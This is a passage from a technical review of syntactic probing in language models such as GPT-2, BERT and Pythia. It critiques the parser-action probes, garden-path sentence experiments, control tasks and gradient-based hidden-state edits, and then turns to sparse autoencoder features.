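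The MLP probe did better than the geometric probe, as expected from its weaker assumptions. The no-stack probe predicted parser actions best, with the lowest perplexity of the three, but had a lower attachment score than the MLP probe. This difference between action prediction and parsing accuracy affects what the probes show about GPT-2.

Part of the perplexity gap may come from the design of the probes that use a stack. In the band sentence, the top two stack items are ROOT and "went" at both step 14, where the correct action is GEN, and step 16, where it is RIGHT-ARC. The MLP probe receives the same two vectors at both steps, so it has to give the same probabilities. If it gives GEN a probability of $p$, the two correct actions have a joint probability of at most $p(1-p)$, which cannot exceed 1/4.

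The same conflict arises whenever a word that will attach to a head on its left also has dependents on its right, as with "party" before and after "that was raging". The geometric probe has the same problem, but the no-stack probe can use the actions in between to tell the two occasions apart. In a search, the conflict at ROOT matters less, because GEN is no longer an option once no words remain.

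The no-stack probe's lower attachment score may have a similarly mundane cause. The actions it summarised in training were always correct, but during a search the summary can include mistakes, which may affect every later prediction. A mistake can also give the MLP probe the wrong pair of words, but it does not change those words' hidden states. Eisape and colleagues did not test either explanation.

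### Who holds the stack

From these results, they suggest that the best current account of parsing in such models "may be stack-based but not necessarily geometry-based". They assume that strong language models are good incremental parsers, and infer that the probe that parses best is probably closest to what the model does. The MLP probe parses best, and its inputs depend only on the stack.

But the search procedure maintains the stack outside GPT-2. It tracks which two items are on top, looks up the hidden states of their root words, and removes each word once it has a head. GPT-2 supplies only information about whether two words are linked, in which direction, and perhaps whether one of them is likely to gain more dependents. A model can have this information without a stack. For example, BERT processes all the words of a sentence at once, and its hidden states still yield dependency trees.

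The no-stack probe is also not a clean test of a model without a stack, because a sequence of actions fully determines the stack and the probe's recurrent network could in principle reconstruct it. The network would have to learn to do this from the roughly 40,000 training sentences of the Penn Treebank, whereas the MLP probe has a correct stack from the start. The MLP probe may therefore parse better only because a ready-made stack makes a probe easier to train, in which case its advantage would not be evidence of how GPT-2 organises syntax.

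The search procedure also sets the maximum number of parses. Eisape and colleagues chose a beam size of ten, so the beam is not evidence that GPT-2 itself keeps more than one parse.

A more direct test would read the stack from the current hidden state alone, with no record of the earlier actions. At "went", a probe would have to recover that "party" is the next item down. Such tests are easier to set up with artificial languages. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), for example, uses nested brackets, where the top of the stack is always the most recent unclosed bracket.

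Hanna and Mueller doubt that a language model works like the parser the probe assumes. They used their own MLP action probes without the stack or the search, and only to estimate the relation between a verb and a noun. This narrower use fits the evidence better. It requires GPT-2 or a similar model to encode relations between words, but not to run an arc-standard parser.

### Whether the probe has learned to parse by itself

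A general objection to probes applies even to the claim about pairs of words. *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021) argues that a syntactic probe differs from an ordinary dependency parser mainly in the researcher's intent. Both learn from annotated sentences to predict structure from vectors. If the vectors identify the words and the probe is powerful enough, the probe may learn to do much of the parsing itself.

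*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) offers a way to check. For the task of finding each word's head, the control task randomly assigns each vocabulary item one of three behaviours: attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last word. For example, "party" might always attach to the first word. Nothing in English grammar predicts these answers, so a probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

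Hewitt and Liang tested three kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo. One is a bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words with a single matrix, and the other two are MLPs.

| Probe | Correct heads | Control task | Selectivity | Selectivity with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 93.9% | 92.0% | 1.9 | 1.3 |

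The MLPs predicted more heads correctly, but they learned the random task about as well as the real one. Dropout, which switches off a random share of units during training (here 40%), barely helped. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights worked better, but even the best settings gave the MLPs selectivities of only 6.2 and 3.0. Hewitt and Liang conclude that MLPs with hundreds of hidden units are larger than these tasks need.

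The MLP action probe falls in that range, since its hidden layers have as many units as GPT-2's hidden states, and Eisape and colleagues trained it with 20% dropout between layers. They acknowledge this possible confound but report no control task. The ELMo result doesn't carry over directly, because the action probe chooses among three actions rather than all the words in a sentence. Still, it makes the MLP probe's accuracy alone weak evidence about GPT-2.

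But low selectivity does not prove that a probe ignored the syntax in the hidden states. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being too unlike language. In a control task for parts of speech, "love" always has the same label, whereas in English it can be a noun or a verb depending on context. The ideal model for the control task memorises a label for each word. A probe that can do this may still rely on context when the task requires it.

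A better control would account for the shortcut most likely to help the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters as they solve problems. The shortcut there is position in the chain of reasoning, so one control shuffles the labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 of the main probes did better than this control. For parser actions, the equivalent would be to shuffle actions among word pairs with the same parts of speech and the same distance between them. A probe that beat this control would have to use information more specific than those cues.

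Eisape and colleagues rely instead on agreement between several kinds of evidence. The probes parse sentences and also predict some of GPT-2's preferences on ambiguous ones. Edits to hidden states made with the MLP probe shift GPT-2's predictions in the expected direction, though the effects are small in absolute terms. The edits best address the worry about memorisation, because if the probe had learned to parse entirely by itself, there would be no reason to expect them to work. But they do not show whether GPT-2 itself keeps a stack, because an edit that makes "party" look more like the object of "left" changes information about a pair of words, which GPT-2 could use with or without a stack.

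Hanna and Mueller compared the sparse autoencoder features that most affect the probe's choice between an arc and GEN with those that most affect the model's next-word predictions. These features are the units of a separate network that rewrites each hidden state using only a few active units. Random sets of features would hardly overlap, but in the embeddings the probe's top features included 60% to 80% of the features important for prediction, and in layers 3 and 4 they included 35% to 45%. The overlap in the embeddings is less informative because most features there only detect particular words. The features in layers 3 and 4 include detectors for subjects and objects, so the overlap there suggests that the probe draws partly on syntactic information that the model uses.

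### Larger models

The original results date from 2022 and come from models that are small by current standards. Hanna and Mueller later probed an even smaller model, Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters. They reported attachment scores similar to those for GPT-2, except in the last layer, where the probe often got the direction of arcs wrong. No published study appears to have trained action probes on models with many billions of parameters.

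In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained structural probes and two other kinds of syntactic probe on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their results for GPT-2 closely match those of Eisape and colleagues. They also compared the probes' accuracy with the models' performance on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Models whose hidden states yielded more accurate trees did not reliably score higher.

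They also checked whether the probe found the arc that a test depends on, such as the one between a subject and its verb. The probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only about 40% to 60% of cases. This undermines the stack argument's assumption that the probe with the best parses is the best guide to how the model handles syntax.

*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) examined where such probes fail in BERT and two left-to-right models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B. The probes tended to link words that were close together. In simple sentences, separating the subject from its verb by three words lowered accuracy on that arc by about 40 percentage points. For the most deeply embedded structures, the probes did no better than the raw distances between hidden states. Overall, they still recovered far more correct arcs than the baselines,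 and word predictability had little effect on their accuracy.

A bias towards nearby words is especially concerning for NP/Z sentences, because the noun phrase directly follows the verb that might take it as an object. Part of a probe's preference for the object reading could come from that closeness. The finding concerns structural probes, so it applies most directly to the geometric action probe, which starts from the same distances. The MLP probe could learn a similar shortcut, but nobody seems to have tested this.

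*Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) covers 24 models, from 124 million parameters to 70 billion, the largest size in this line of work. It looks for the role of a noun phrase, such as subject or object, and not for parser actions.

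## What the probes report as a sentence unfolds

Parsing scores are averages over ordinary newspaper sentences, so they reveal little about garden paths. To see what happens at a disambiguating word, Eisape and colleagues first applied the structural probe to GPT-2's hidden states for an NP/Z pair that begins "Even though the band left the party".

### How "went" removes an arc

Up to "party", the minimum spanning tree linked "party" to "left", as in the object reading. That link disappeared at "went", because the tree depends on relative distances and "went" added new ones.

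Diego-Simón and colleagues find the tree with Kruskal's algorithm, a standard method. It goes through the pairs of words from the closest to the furthest apart and links each pair unless earlier links already connect them. With three words, it always leaves out the pair that is furthest apart. The squared distances below are invented.

| Pair | Before "went" | "Went" close to both words | "Went" close only to "party" |
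|---|---|---|---|
| left, party | 1.4 (link) | 1.4 (no link) | 1.4 (link) |
| party, went | | 0.9 (link) | 0.9 (link) |
| left, went | | 1.2 (link) | 1.8 (no link) |

The distance between "left" and "party" is 1.4 in every column. In the third column it is the longest of the three distances, so the object arc disappears. Eisape and colleagues describe the change as "went" being closer to "party" than "left" is. The last column shows that this is not quite enough, because "left" must also be closer to "went" than to "party". Otherwise "party" is linked to both verbs, as if it were the object of "left" and the subject of "went".

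Their initial hypothesis was that GPT-2's hidden states preserve some uncertainty about the structure, which later states can use. But a model that had committed entirely to the object reading could produce the same change in the tree on reaching "went". The squared distance from a midpoint to either end is a quarter of the squared distance between the ends, so a new state that falls between "left" and "party" can break their link, however close they are.

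The evidence is also thin. Eisape and colleagues illustrate the change with one pair of sentences and do not report how often it occurs. Structural probes also tend to link adjacent words, and in "the party went on" the subject is next to the verb, so this tendency alone would give the right answer. Diego-Simón and colleagues tested an extended structural probe on sentences like "The mouse by the cat moves", where the noun next to the verb is not its subject. The probe often linked the verb to both nouns, and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. They suggest this is partly because so many arcs in the training data join adjacent words. A better test would be the sentences that Futrell and colleagues wrote, such as "the vet with his new assistant took off the muzzle", where the subject is "vet" but the noun next to the verb is "assistant".

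### Encoders that recompute every state

In GPT-2, the tree changes because a new point joins points that stay where they are. In a bidirectional encoder such as BERT, the old points can move. Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, studied encoders that start again from the first word each time a new word arrives, a procedure known as restart-incrementality. If $h_i^{(t)}$ is the hidden state of word $i$ after the model has read $t$ words, then

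$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{left-to-right model:}&\quad h_i^{(t)} = h_i^{(i)} \quad \text{for all } t \ge i \\
\text{restarted encoder:}&\quad h_i^{(t)} = f_i(w_1, \ldots, w_t)
\end{aligned}
$$

Restarting at each word requires $n(n+1)/2$ word computations per layer for a sentence of $n$ words. The nine-word sentence "Even though the band left the party went on" therefore requires 45 instead of 9.

Madureira and colleagues used 24 NP/S and 24 MV/RR sentences, each with an unambiguous control. One NP/S sentence was "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", and its control had "that" after "noticed". As each sentence unfolded, they measured the cosine distance between each word's current state and its state at the end of the sentence. This distance is 0 for vectors that point in the same direction. While BERT processed "the grant", the state of "noticed" was further from its final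 version than in the control. One word after "gained", this difference had almost vanished. The effect was much smaller for the state of "grant".

The verb's state shifted by 0.15 on average when BERT read the second word of the disambiguating region. In the control sentences, the fourth word after a given word shifted that word's state by about 0.05. MV/RR sentences gave similar results, except that the difference from the control began at the first verb.

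GPT-2 cannot store this information in the same place. "The professor noticed" is the same in both versions, so GPT-2's state for "noticed" is identical whether or not "that" follows. Any difference has to be in the states of "the grant" and later words. Madureira and colleagues looked for such differences in GPT-2, correcting for the extra word with a similar pair of sentences built around "said". The differences appeared in the middle layers but hardly at all in the last layer. In OPT, another left-to-right model, the difference persisted. The researchers interpret the middle-layer difference as a lack of commitment in the ambiguous version. But a model that had committed to the object reading would also show a difference, because the version with "that" has the other structure.

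Madureira and colleagues also restarted two encoder-based dependency parsers, which revised their arcs as new words came in. For the RoBERTa-based parser, large shifts in arc probabilities correlated with actual arc changes at 0.95 for NP/S sentences and 0.86 for MV/RR sentences. The paper concludes that restarted encoders commit early and then revise. This is reanalysis in the narrow sense because the encoder reprocesses the earlier words, but it does so at every new word, not only after a garden path. BERT was trained on complete text, so some of the changes may come from feeding it unfinished sentences. The controls reduce this problem because they are unfinished too.

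Madureira and colleagues argue that left-to-right models cannot revise their first analysis. This is true of anything decoded from a single earlier state, such as a word's part of speech, but an arc decoded from several states can still change, as the one between "left" and "party" did. Fixed states also don't seem to make syntax harder to decode in general. Across the 147 probing studies that Graichen and colleagues analysed, whether a model was causal had no significant effect on the reported accuracy.

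### Four continuations

Distances don't provide probabilities, so Eisape and colleagues used the action probes for a comparison with GPT-2's own predictions. They extended the NP/Z sentences from Futrell and colleagues, giving each beginning four types of continuation.

| Type | Example after "Even though the band left the party" | Compatible reading |
|---|---|---|
| Object | "the fans went home." | "party" is the object of "left" |
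| No object | "went on." | "party" is the subject of "went" |
| Both | "that was raging …" | either |
| Neither | a full stop | none, because the main clause is missing |

The surprisal of a continuation is the sum of the surprisals of its words, including the full stop.

The last two types are controls. If a change to the prefix raised GPT-2's surprisal in general, it would affect the controls too, whereas a shift between the two readings should mainly affect the first two types.

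The "neither" type is ungrammatical only because "Even though" requires a main clause, and a model may not have learned this. Futrell and colleagues had tested the same requirement with 23 sets of sentences such as "As the doctor studied the textbook." Only two of their four models, GRNN and the RNNG, assigned reliably higher surprisal to ending the sentence without a main clause when "As" was present.

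### Changing the verb

For the first comparison, Eisape and colleagues replaced a verb that can take an object, such as "left", with an intransitive one, such as "performed". The no-object continuation should be more probable after "Even though the band performed the party", and its surprisal was indeed lower in both sizes of GPT-2. (One sentence and a caption in the paper state the direction the wrong way round.) The "both" and "neither" continuations hardly changed. This didn't quite match the prediction that "both" would become more probable whichever reading the prefix favoured.

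The object continuation hardly changed either, which they found somewhat surprising. If "performed" cannot take "the party" as its object, "the fans went home" should become much less probable. This may be partly because surprisal is logarithmic. Suppose the verb swap raises the probability of no-object continuations from 0.01 to 0.04 and lowers that of object continuations by the same amount, from 0.60 to 0.57. Surprisal then falls by 2 bits for the no-object continuations but rises by only 0.07 bits for the object continuations. This would still mean that in GPT-2 an intransitive verb makes an object less probable without ruling it out.

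Hanna and Mueller found similar behaviour when they changed the verb in sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill" to "rejected" or "arrived". They compared the probability of a comma as the next token, which fits the reading where "the bill" is the verb's object, with that of "was", which fits the reading where "the bill" starts a new clause. The preference for the comma was stronger with "rejected", which requires an object. With "arrived", which cannot take one, the preference in Pythia-70m fell only to around zero. Adding a comma straight after the verb made "was" the more probable next token. Hanna and Mueller point out that such sentences are unnatural without that added comma, and that "was" captures only part of the probability of the no-object reading.

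Another weakness of comparing the same continuation after two different verbs is that "went on" might be more common in texts about performing than in texts about leaving, regardless of syntax. Futrell and colleagues avoided this by comparing garden-path effects, which subtract any general association between the verb and the later words. Eisape and colleagues compared the surprisals directly, and their control continuations rule out a general change in surprisal but not a specific association between "performed" and "went on".

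The probe comparison uses the first action that separates the two parses, which is the decision whether to attach "party" to the verb. The MLP probe shifted in the same direction as GPT-2, favoring the no-object parse more after an intransitive verb.

GEN can also mean that an object has more modifiers to come, which makes its probability hard to interpret. A comparison between verbs partly avoids the problem if it uses RIGHT-ARC. Let $m$ be the probability that an object gains further modifiers. Then $P(\text{RIGHT-ARC}) = (1-m)\,P(\text{object})$, and if $m$ is the same for both verbs, it cancels:

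$$\log \frac{P_{\textit{left}}(\text{RIGHT-ARC})}{P_{\textit{performed}}(\text{RIGHT-ARC})} = \log \frac{P_{\textit{left}}(\text{object})}{P_{\textit{performed}}(\text{object})}$$

The change in the surprisal of RIGHT-ARC therefore measures the change in the object reading, even though neither probability alone gives the probability of that reading.

### Changing the ending

The other comparison keeps the parse the same and changes the words after "party". Eisape and colleagues calculated the likelihood each probe assigned to each of a sentence's two parses, once with an ending that fits that parse and once with an ending that fits the other. All three probes assigned a parse a lower likelihood when the ending contradicted it, and the difference was largest for the MLP probe.

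GPT-2's states and the probabilities of the parser actions are the same up to "party" with either ending, so the whole difference must come from later actions, such as the arc that makes "party" the subject of "went". This result is a probabilistic counterpart of the change in the spanning tree, and a preference for adjacent words could contribute to it in the same way.

It also does not show that the correct parse is the most likely one. In the earlier beam-search example, the no-object parse had a probability of 0.36 after "went", compared with 0.57 for the object parse. Suppose that with the other ending, an arc from "fans" to "party" gets only 0.05, which leaves the no-object parse with 0.02. The no-object parse is then 18 times as likely with the fitting ending, but it is still less likely than the object parse.

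### What agreement leaves open

The probes were trained on parsed newspaper text, not on GPT-2's predictions, so their training did not force them to shift in the same direction as GPT-2. The agreement shows that GPT-2's hidden states contain information about how a verb affects attachment, and that a probe can turn this information into preferences like GPT-2's. It does not show that GPT-2 uses the same information to predict the next word.

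The verb could influence the probe's output and GPT-2's prediction independently. One of the MLP probe's two inputs is the verb's hidden state. Even if that state only identified the word "performed", the probe could have learned from the newspaper text that such verbs rarely take objects. GPT-2 could have learned separately that "went on" is more likely after "performed the party", without representing an attachment. Eisape and colleagues do not report the same comparison on layer 0, where the states contain no context. It would show how much of the probe's shift comes from the verb's identity alone.

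They also report averages over their sentences, which don't show whether the probe shifts most on the same sentences where GPT-2 does. Agarwal and colleagues compared probes and behaviour sentence by sentence on other constructions and found a weak match.

Agarwal and colleagues also showed that a probe's accuracy can correlate with a model's behaviour for reasons unrelated to syntax. They trained a control probe to recover distances between context-free word vectors, using only pairs of words with the same part of speech. The probe learned nothing about sentence structure, yet across models its accuracy was strongly correlated with performance on a grammatical test of irregular word forms. Better hidden states can apparently improve both a probe's accuracy and a model's predictions without one depending on the other. Agarwal and colleagues compared different models, whereas Eisape and colleagues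 compared sentences within one model, but the same problem of a common cause arises in both. Finding out whether a model's predictions depend on the information a probe recovers requires changing the hidden states while keeping the words the same.

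## Editing hidden states towards one parse

Eisape and colleagues used the action probes themselves to edit GPT-2's hidden states for prefixes like "Even though the band left the party". They changed the states so that the probe gave a chosen parse a higher probability, then measured whether GPT-2 gave a higher probability to continuations that fit that parse. The method comes from *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), which tested it on BERT.

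### From probe to edit

The edit follows the gradient of the probe's output, a vector that points in the direction in which the output rises fastest. Training a network uses gradients to adjust its weights. Here the weights of GPT-2 and the probe stay fixed, and only the hidden states change:

1. Choose a target parse state, such as the one in which "party" is the object of "left".
2. Run GPT-2 on the prefix and take its hidden states at one layer.
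3. Compute the probability that the probe gives the target, and the gradient of that probability with respect to the hidden states.
4. Move the hidden states a small step along the gradient, then repeat steps 3 and 4.
5. Put the edited hidden states back into GPT-2 and run the remaining layers.
6. Compare the surprisal of each continuation with its surprisal in the unedited model.

Step 4 uses the update

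$$\hat{h} = h + \epsilon \, \nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$$

where $a$ is the action sequence of the target and $\epsilon$ is the step size. Eisape and colleagues carried out the procedure at each layer, once for each parse.

In the band sentence, the two targets share every action before the choice between RIGHT-ARC and GEN. These shared actions, such as the arc from "left" to "band", also affect the gradient, and at the start they push the hidden states in the same direction in both edits. Comparing the two edits therefore isolates the ambiguity better than comparing either one with the unedited model.

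GPT-2 processes the words of the continuation as usual up to the edited layer. In later layers, these words can attend to the edited states. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, so an edit at layer 2 leaves ten layers in which "went" can attend to the edited states of "left" and "party". No attention follows the last layer, so an edit there can change only the prediction of the word directly after "party".

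### A worked example

Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, $h = (0, -0.5)$, and the probe gives the no-object parse the probability $P = \sigma(w \cdot h)$ with $w = (1, 2)$. Then $w \cdot h = -1$ and $P = 0.27$. The gradient is

$$\nabla_h P = P(1-P)\,w = 0.27 \times 0.73 \times (1, 2) \approx (0.20, 0.39)$$

One step of size 1 moves the hidden state to $(0.20, -0.11)$. Now $w \cdot h$ is about $-0.02$, and the probe's output is 0.50.

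A small enough step along the gradient always raises the probe's output, whatever the probe has learned and whether or not the language model uses it, so this rise is not evidence about the model. Only a change in the model's next-word predictions counts as evidence.

The table adds two imaginary models that have this hidden state and choose between "went" and "the" as the next word. Model A gives "went" the probability $\sigma(h_1 + h_2)$, and model B gives it $\sigma(2h_1 - h_2)$.

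| Steps | Hidden state | Probe: no-object parse | Model A: "went" | Model B: "went" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, −0.5) | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | (0.20, −0.11) | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 2 | (0.45, 0.39) | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

The edit makes "went" more probable in model A. It doesn't change model B's prediction, which depends on a direction orthogonal to the edit. The probe's output is the same for both models.

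Step length is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is largest at $P = 0.5$. If an edit starts at $P = 0.6$, its steps shorten as $P$ approaches 1. If it starts at 0.4, they lengthen until $P$ reaches 0.5 and then shorten. The same number of steps can therefore produce a longer edit towards the less favoured parse.

### Earlier edits to BERT

Tucker and colleagues used 60 sentences in which a masked word determines which of two parses is correct, such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran". An adverb like "immediately" makes "the vet" the subject of "ran", while a pronoun like "she" makes it the object of "scratched". They measured the probability that BERT gave to adverbs among 18 candidate words.

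The edits used structural probes trained to predict either distance or depth. With a three-layer distance probe, at layers 5 to 19 of the model's 24, adverbs were reliably more probable after an edit towards the adverb parse than after one towards the pronoun parse. Edits with a linear distance probe had a weaker effect, and edits with depth probes had no consistent effect.

Tucker and colleagues also edited the hidden states of a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions about a text. The choice of layer affected the answers more than the choice of parse did. The probe recovered the intended trees from the edited states, so by that measure the edits had succeeded. They took these results as a sign that the model might not use the syntax the probes detect, but noted that this was not proof.

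A follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022), traced part of the failure to the probes. BERT stores much of its syntactic information more than once. The researchers estimated that one half of a hidden state contained 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree and the other half 2.6 (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms). Together, the halves contained only 2.7 nats, so most of the information was in both. If the probe relies on one copy and the model on another, an edit changes the probe's output but not the model's predictions, as in model B above.

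The remedy was dropout at the probe's input, which forces the probe to use every copy. With 40% dropout, depth probes produced clear effects in the original BERT, and edits also changed the question-answering model's answers. In two other models, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, edits still never moved predictions by more than one percentage point.

Dropout also made the probes worse at parsing, even though edits made with them worked better. This is another reason not to choose a probe by parsing accuracy alone.

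### Results for GPT-2

For their edits, Eisape and colleagues trained separate probes with 40% dropout on the hidden states, because this improved the results. They then compared the surprisals of the four types of continuation described earlier.

| Probe used for the edit | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | no shift of the expected kind | no shift of the expected kind |
| MLP | expected shift at several layers, largest at layer 2 | expected shift at several layers |
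| No-stack | no shift of the expected kind | not trained |

With the MLP probe, edits towards the object parse favoured "the fans went home", and edits towards the no-object parse favoured "went on". The largest effect was at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where no-object continuations became "~8 fold (3 nats)" more probable on average.

These two figures do not match. A surprisal difference of 3 corresponds to a change in probability of about 8-fold ($2^3$) if the unit was bits, or about 20-fold ($e^3$) if it was nats. Either factor applies to the whole continuation, including the full stop. For "went on." an 8-fold increase amounts to doubling the probability of each of the three tokens.

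Eisape and colleagues nevertheless describe their effects as significant at many layers but "small in absolute terms". A large ratio can go with a small change in probability; for example, an 8-fold increase from 0.002 gives 0.016, which would leave the no-object continuation very unlikely. Layer 2 also had the largest effect of the layers they tried, and the largest of many estimates tends to overstate the true effect.

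Eisape and colleagues describe the effects on the "both" and "neither" continuations as less interpretable. They expected "that was raging" to become more probable after either edit and the probability of the full stop to stay the same, but the MLP edits did not produce this pattern.

The expectation may have been wrong, because it treats the targets as complete readings of the sentence. The edits raise the probability of parser actions, and an arc-standard parser must choose GEN before "that was raging" even if "party" is the object. It must also attach "party" to "left" before it can generate a full stop. This gives different predictions for the two controls:

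| Continuation | Eisape and colleagues' expectation | Edit towards RIGHT-ARC | Edit towards GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the fans went home." | follows the target parse | more probable | less probable |
| "went on." | follows the target parse | less probable | more probable |
| "that was raging …" | more probable after either edit | less probable | more probable |
| full stop | no change | more probable | less probable |

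The predictions for the full stop assume that the edit does not affect what GPT-2 has encoded about "Even though", which requires a main clause. If the controls moved as in the last two columns, this would support the idea that the edit changes something close to a parser action, and would show that it doesn't cleanly select a reading. In newspaper text, a verb followed by a noun and then GEN probably comes more often from an object with a modifier than from a clause without an object. An edit towards GEN might therefore favour "that was raging" at least as much as "went on".

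### What a successful edit shows

The MLP edits show that GPT-2's predictions depend on something that lies at least partly in the direction of the edit, but they don't identify what it is. The earlier comparisons showed only that the probe and the model agreed, and both could have responded to the verb independently.

The shift in GPT-2's predictions could still come from information about the verb. The edit changes the state of "left" as well as that of "party", and at layer 2 the state of "left" probably still holds mostly information about the word itself. An edit towards the no-object parse might make "left" more like "performed", a verb that rarely takes an object. GPT-2's predictions would then shift as they do when researchers replace the verb, even if no hidden state encoded how "party" attaches. Editing only the state of "party" would help to show whether the shift comes from the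 verb or from the parse.

A successful edit also does not show how many parses GPT-2 represented before the edit. The procedure can move the hidden states in either direction, so it can add information about the no-object parse that was not there before. The edit could therefore have the same effect on a model that represented only the object parse as on one that represented both.

Edited states may also be unlike any that the model produces from real text, even when the target parse is valid. Tucker and colleagues acknowledged that their edits resemble adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image make a network misclassify it, but argued that the edits differ because both target parses are valid.

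Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that several common kinds of intervention push states outside their usual range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it can activate pathways that the model never uses on real text, in which case the right prediction would come from the wrong mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, found almost no sign of this in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. However, they tested other types of intervention, and their check can miss unusual combinations of individually normal activity.

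### What a failed edit shows

The failures of the other two probes are weak evidence against the hypotheses behind them. In the 2022 experiments on BERT, researchers turned an apparent failure into a success just by adding dropout when they trained the probe. Eisape and colleagues already used dropout, but other features of their probes could have weakened the edits.

With the geometric probe, an edit towards GEN mainly moves the states of "left" and "party" apart, and an edit towards an arc moves them together. When the distance between them is far from the threshold, the probe's sigmoid is almost flat, so the gradient is close to zero and the states hardly move.

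Editing GPT-2's hidden states cannot change the no-stack probe's summary of past actions, so the more the probe relies on that summary, the less effect the edit can have. This explanation does not involve how GPT-2 represents syntax.

### Missing controls

Eisape and colleagues do not report a control with edits of the same length in random directions. This control matters because the no-object continuation is improbable before any edit, so almost any disturbance that makes GPT-2's predictions less certain could raise its probability. Comparing the edits towards the two parses removes any effect they share, but if one edit is longer than the other, part of the difference between their effects could come from that extra length.

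In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared interventions on 29 linguistic tasks in Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each intervention replaced a hidden state's value along one direction with the value from a contrasting sentence, such as one with a plural subject instead of a singular one. Directions from linear probes changed the log odds of the two possible next words by 1.2 to 3.7 on average, while the random baseline directions changed them by at most 0.05.

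This is encouraging for probe-based interventions in general, but it does not compare edits of equal length. Two sentences that differ in a single feature usually have similar values along a random direction, so swapping those values barely changes the hidden state, while a gradient edit can change it much more.

One random direction is also too few for a control. Amnesic probing removes a property from the hidden states and measures the damage to the model's predictions. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found that results for random directions vary so much that a single random baseline can mislead. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random removals did more damage than one standard removal method in two of three cases. In *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021),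 Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues changed whether BERT's hidden states represented a verb as inside or outside a relative clause, and used ten random subspaces as a control.

A second, separately trained probe could check what the edit changed. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) used such probes to test edits that switched the subject of a sentence between singular and plural in BERT. They scored the edits from 0 to 1 on completeness (how fully the edit changed the subject's grammatical number) and selectivity (how little it changed the number of another noun). Hewitt and Liang use "selectivity" for a different measure, based on control tasks.

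At the last layer, the three gradient methods scored 0.73 to 0.89 for completeness but only 0.37 to 0.40 for selectivity, while a linear method scored 1.00 for completeness and 0.72 for selectivity. But at layers 1 to 9, the gradient methods balanced the two best. This suggests that layer 2 is a reasonable place for a gradient edit, although GPT-2 may differ from BERT. A similar check on the band sentence could show whether an edit towards the no-object parse also changes unrelated properties, such as whether "party" is singular.

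The test could also be reversed, by using the model's output to edit the hidden state and a probe to check the result. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, point out that a probe may separate two values of a property differently from the model. They instead edit without a probe, following the gradient of the model's preference for one next word over another. For the band sentence, such an edit would make "went" more likely by construction, so the test would be whether a probe not used in the edit then gave RIGHT-ARC a lower probability. Tucker and colleagues mentioned edits based on the model's output as a promising direction in 2021, but did not try them.

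## Features and directions that favour one reading

The action probes test for the steps of one particular parser. Hanna and Mueller instead started from a model's preference between two next words and searched its hidden states for whatever causes that preference, without assuming a particular parser. They studied Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b, a Google model with about two billion parameters, because trained sparse autoencoders were publicly available for both.

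They measured the preference as

$$m = P(\text{object continuation}) - P(\textit{was})$$

The object continuation is a comma for NP/Z sentences like "After the politician signed the bill" and a full stop for NP/S sentences like "The guitarist knew the song". Before any intervention, both models gave a higher probability to the comma in NP/Z sentences and to "was" in NP/S sentences, which fits the evidence that NP/S garden paths are easier. Hanna and Mueller left out MV/RR sentences. When the sentence allowed only the reduced relative clause, Pythia gave both of the measured words a low probability, and the word it ranked most likely, "to", fits either reading.

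In early trials, wider sets of words gave the same results as the two single words. The comma is an imperfect sign of an object because it can also open a clause like "which nobody had read", and such a clause could follow "the bill" in either reading.

### Rewriting a hidden state as features

A hidden state in Pythia-70m has 512 numbers, and a single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller cite a unit in BERT that responded to song meanings, objects in containers and historical dates. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the hidden state $x$ as a much longer list of features $f$, most of which are zero for any given word, and then rebuilds the state from them:

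$$
\begin{aligned}
f &= \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big) \\
\hat{x} &= W_d f + b_d
\end{aligned}
$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the vectors $b_e$ and $b_d$ to bring $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while penalising active features. The autoencoders for Pythia have 32,768 features each, 64 times as many as there are numbers in the hidden state. Those for Gemma have 16,384.

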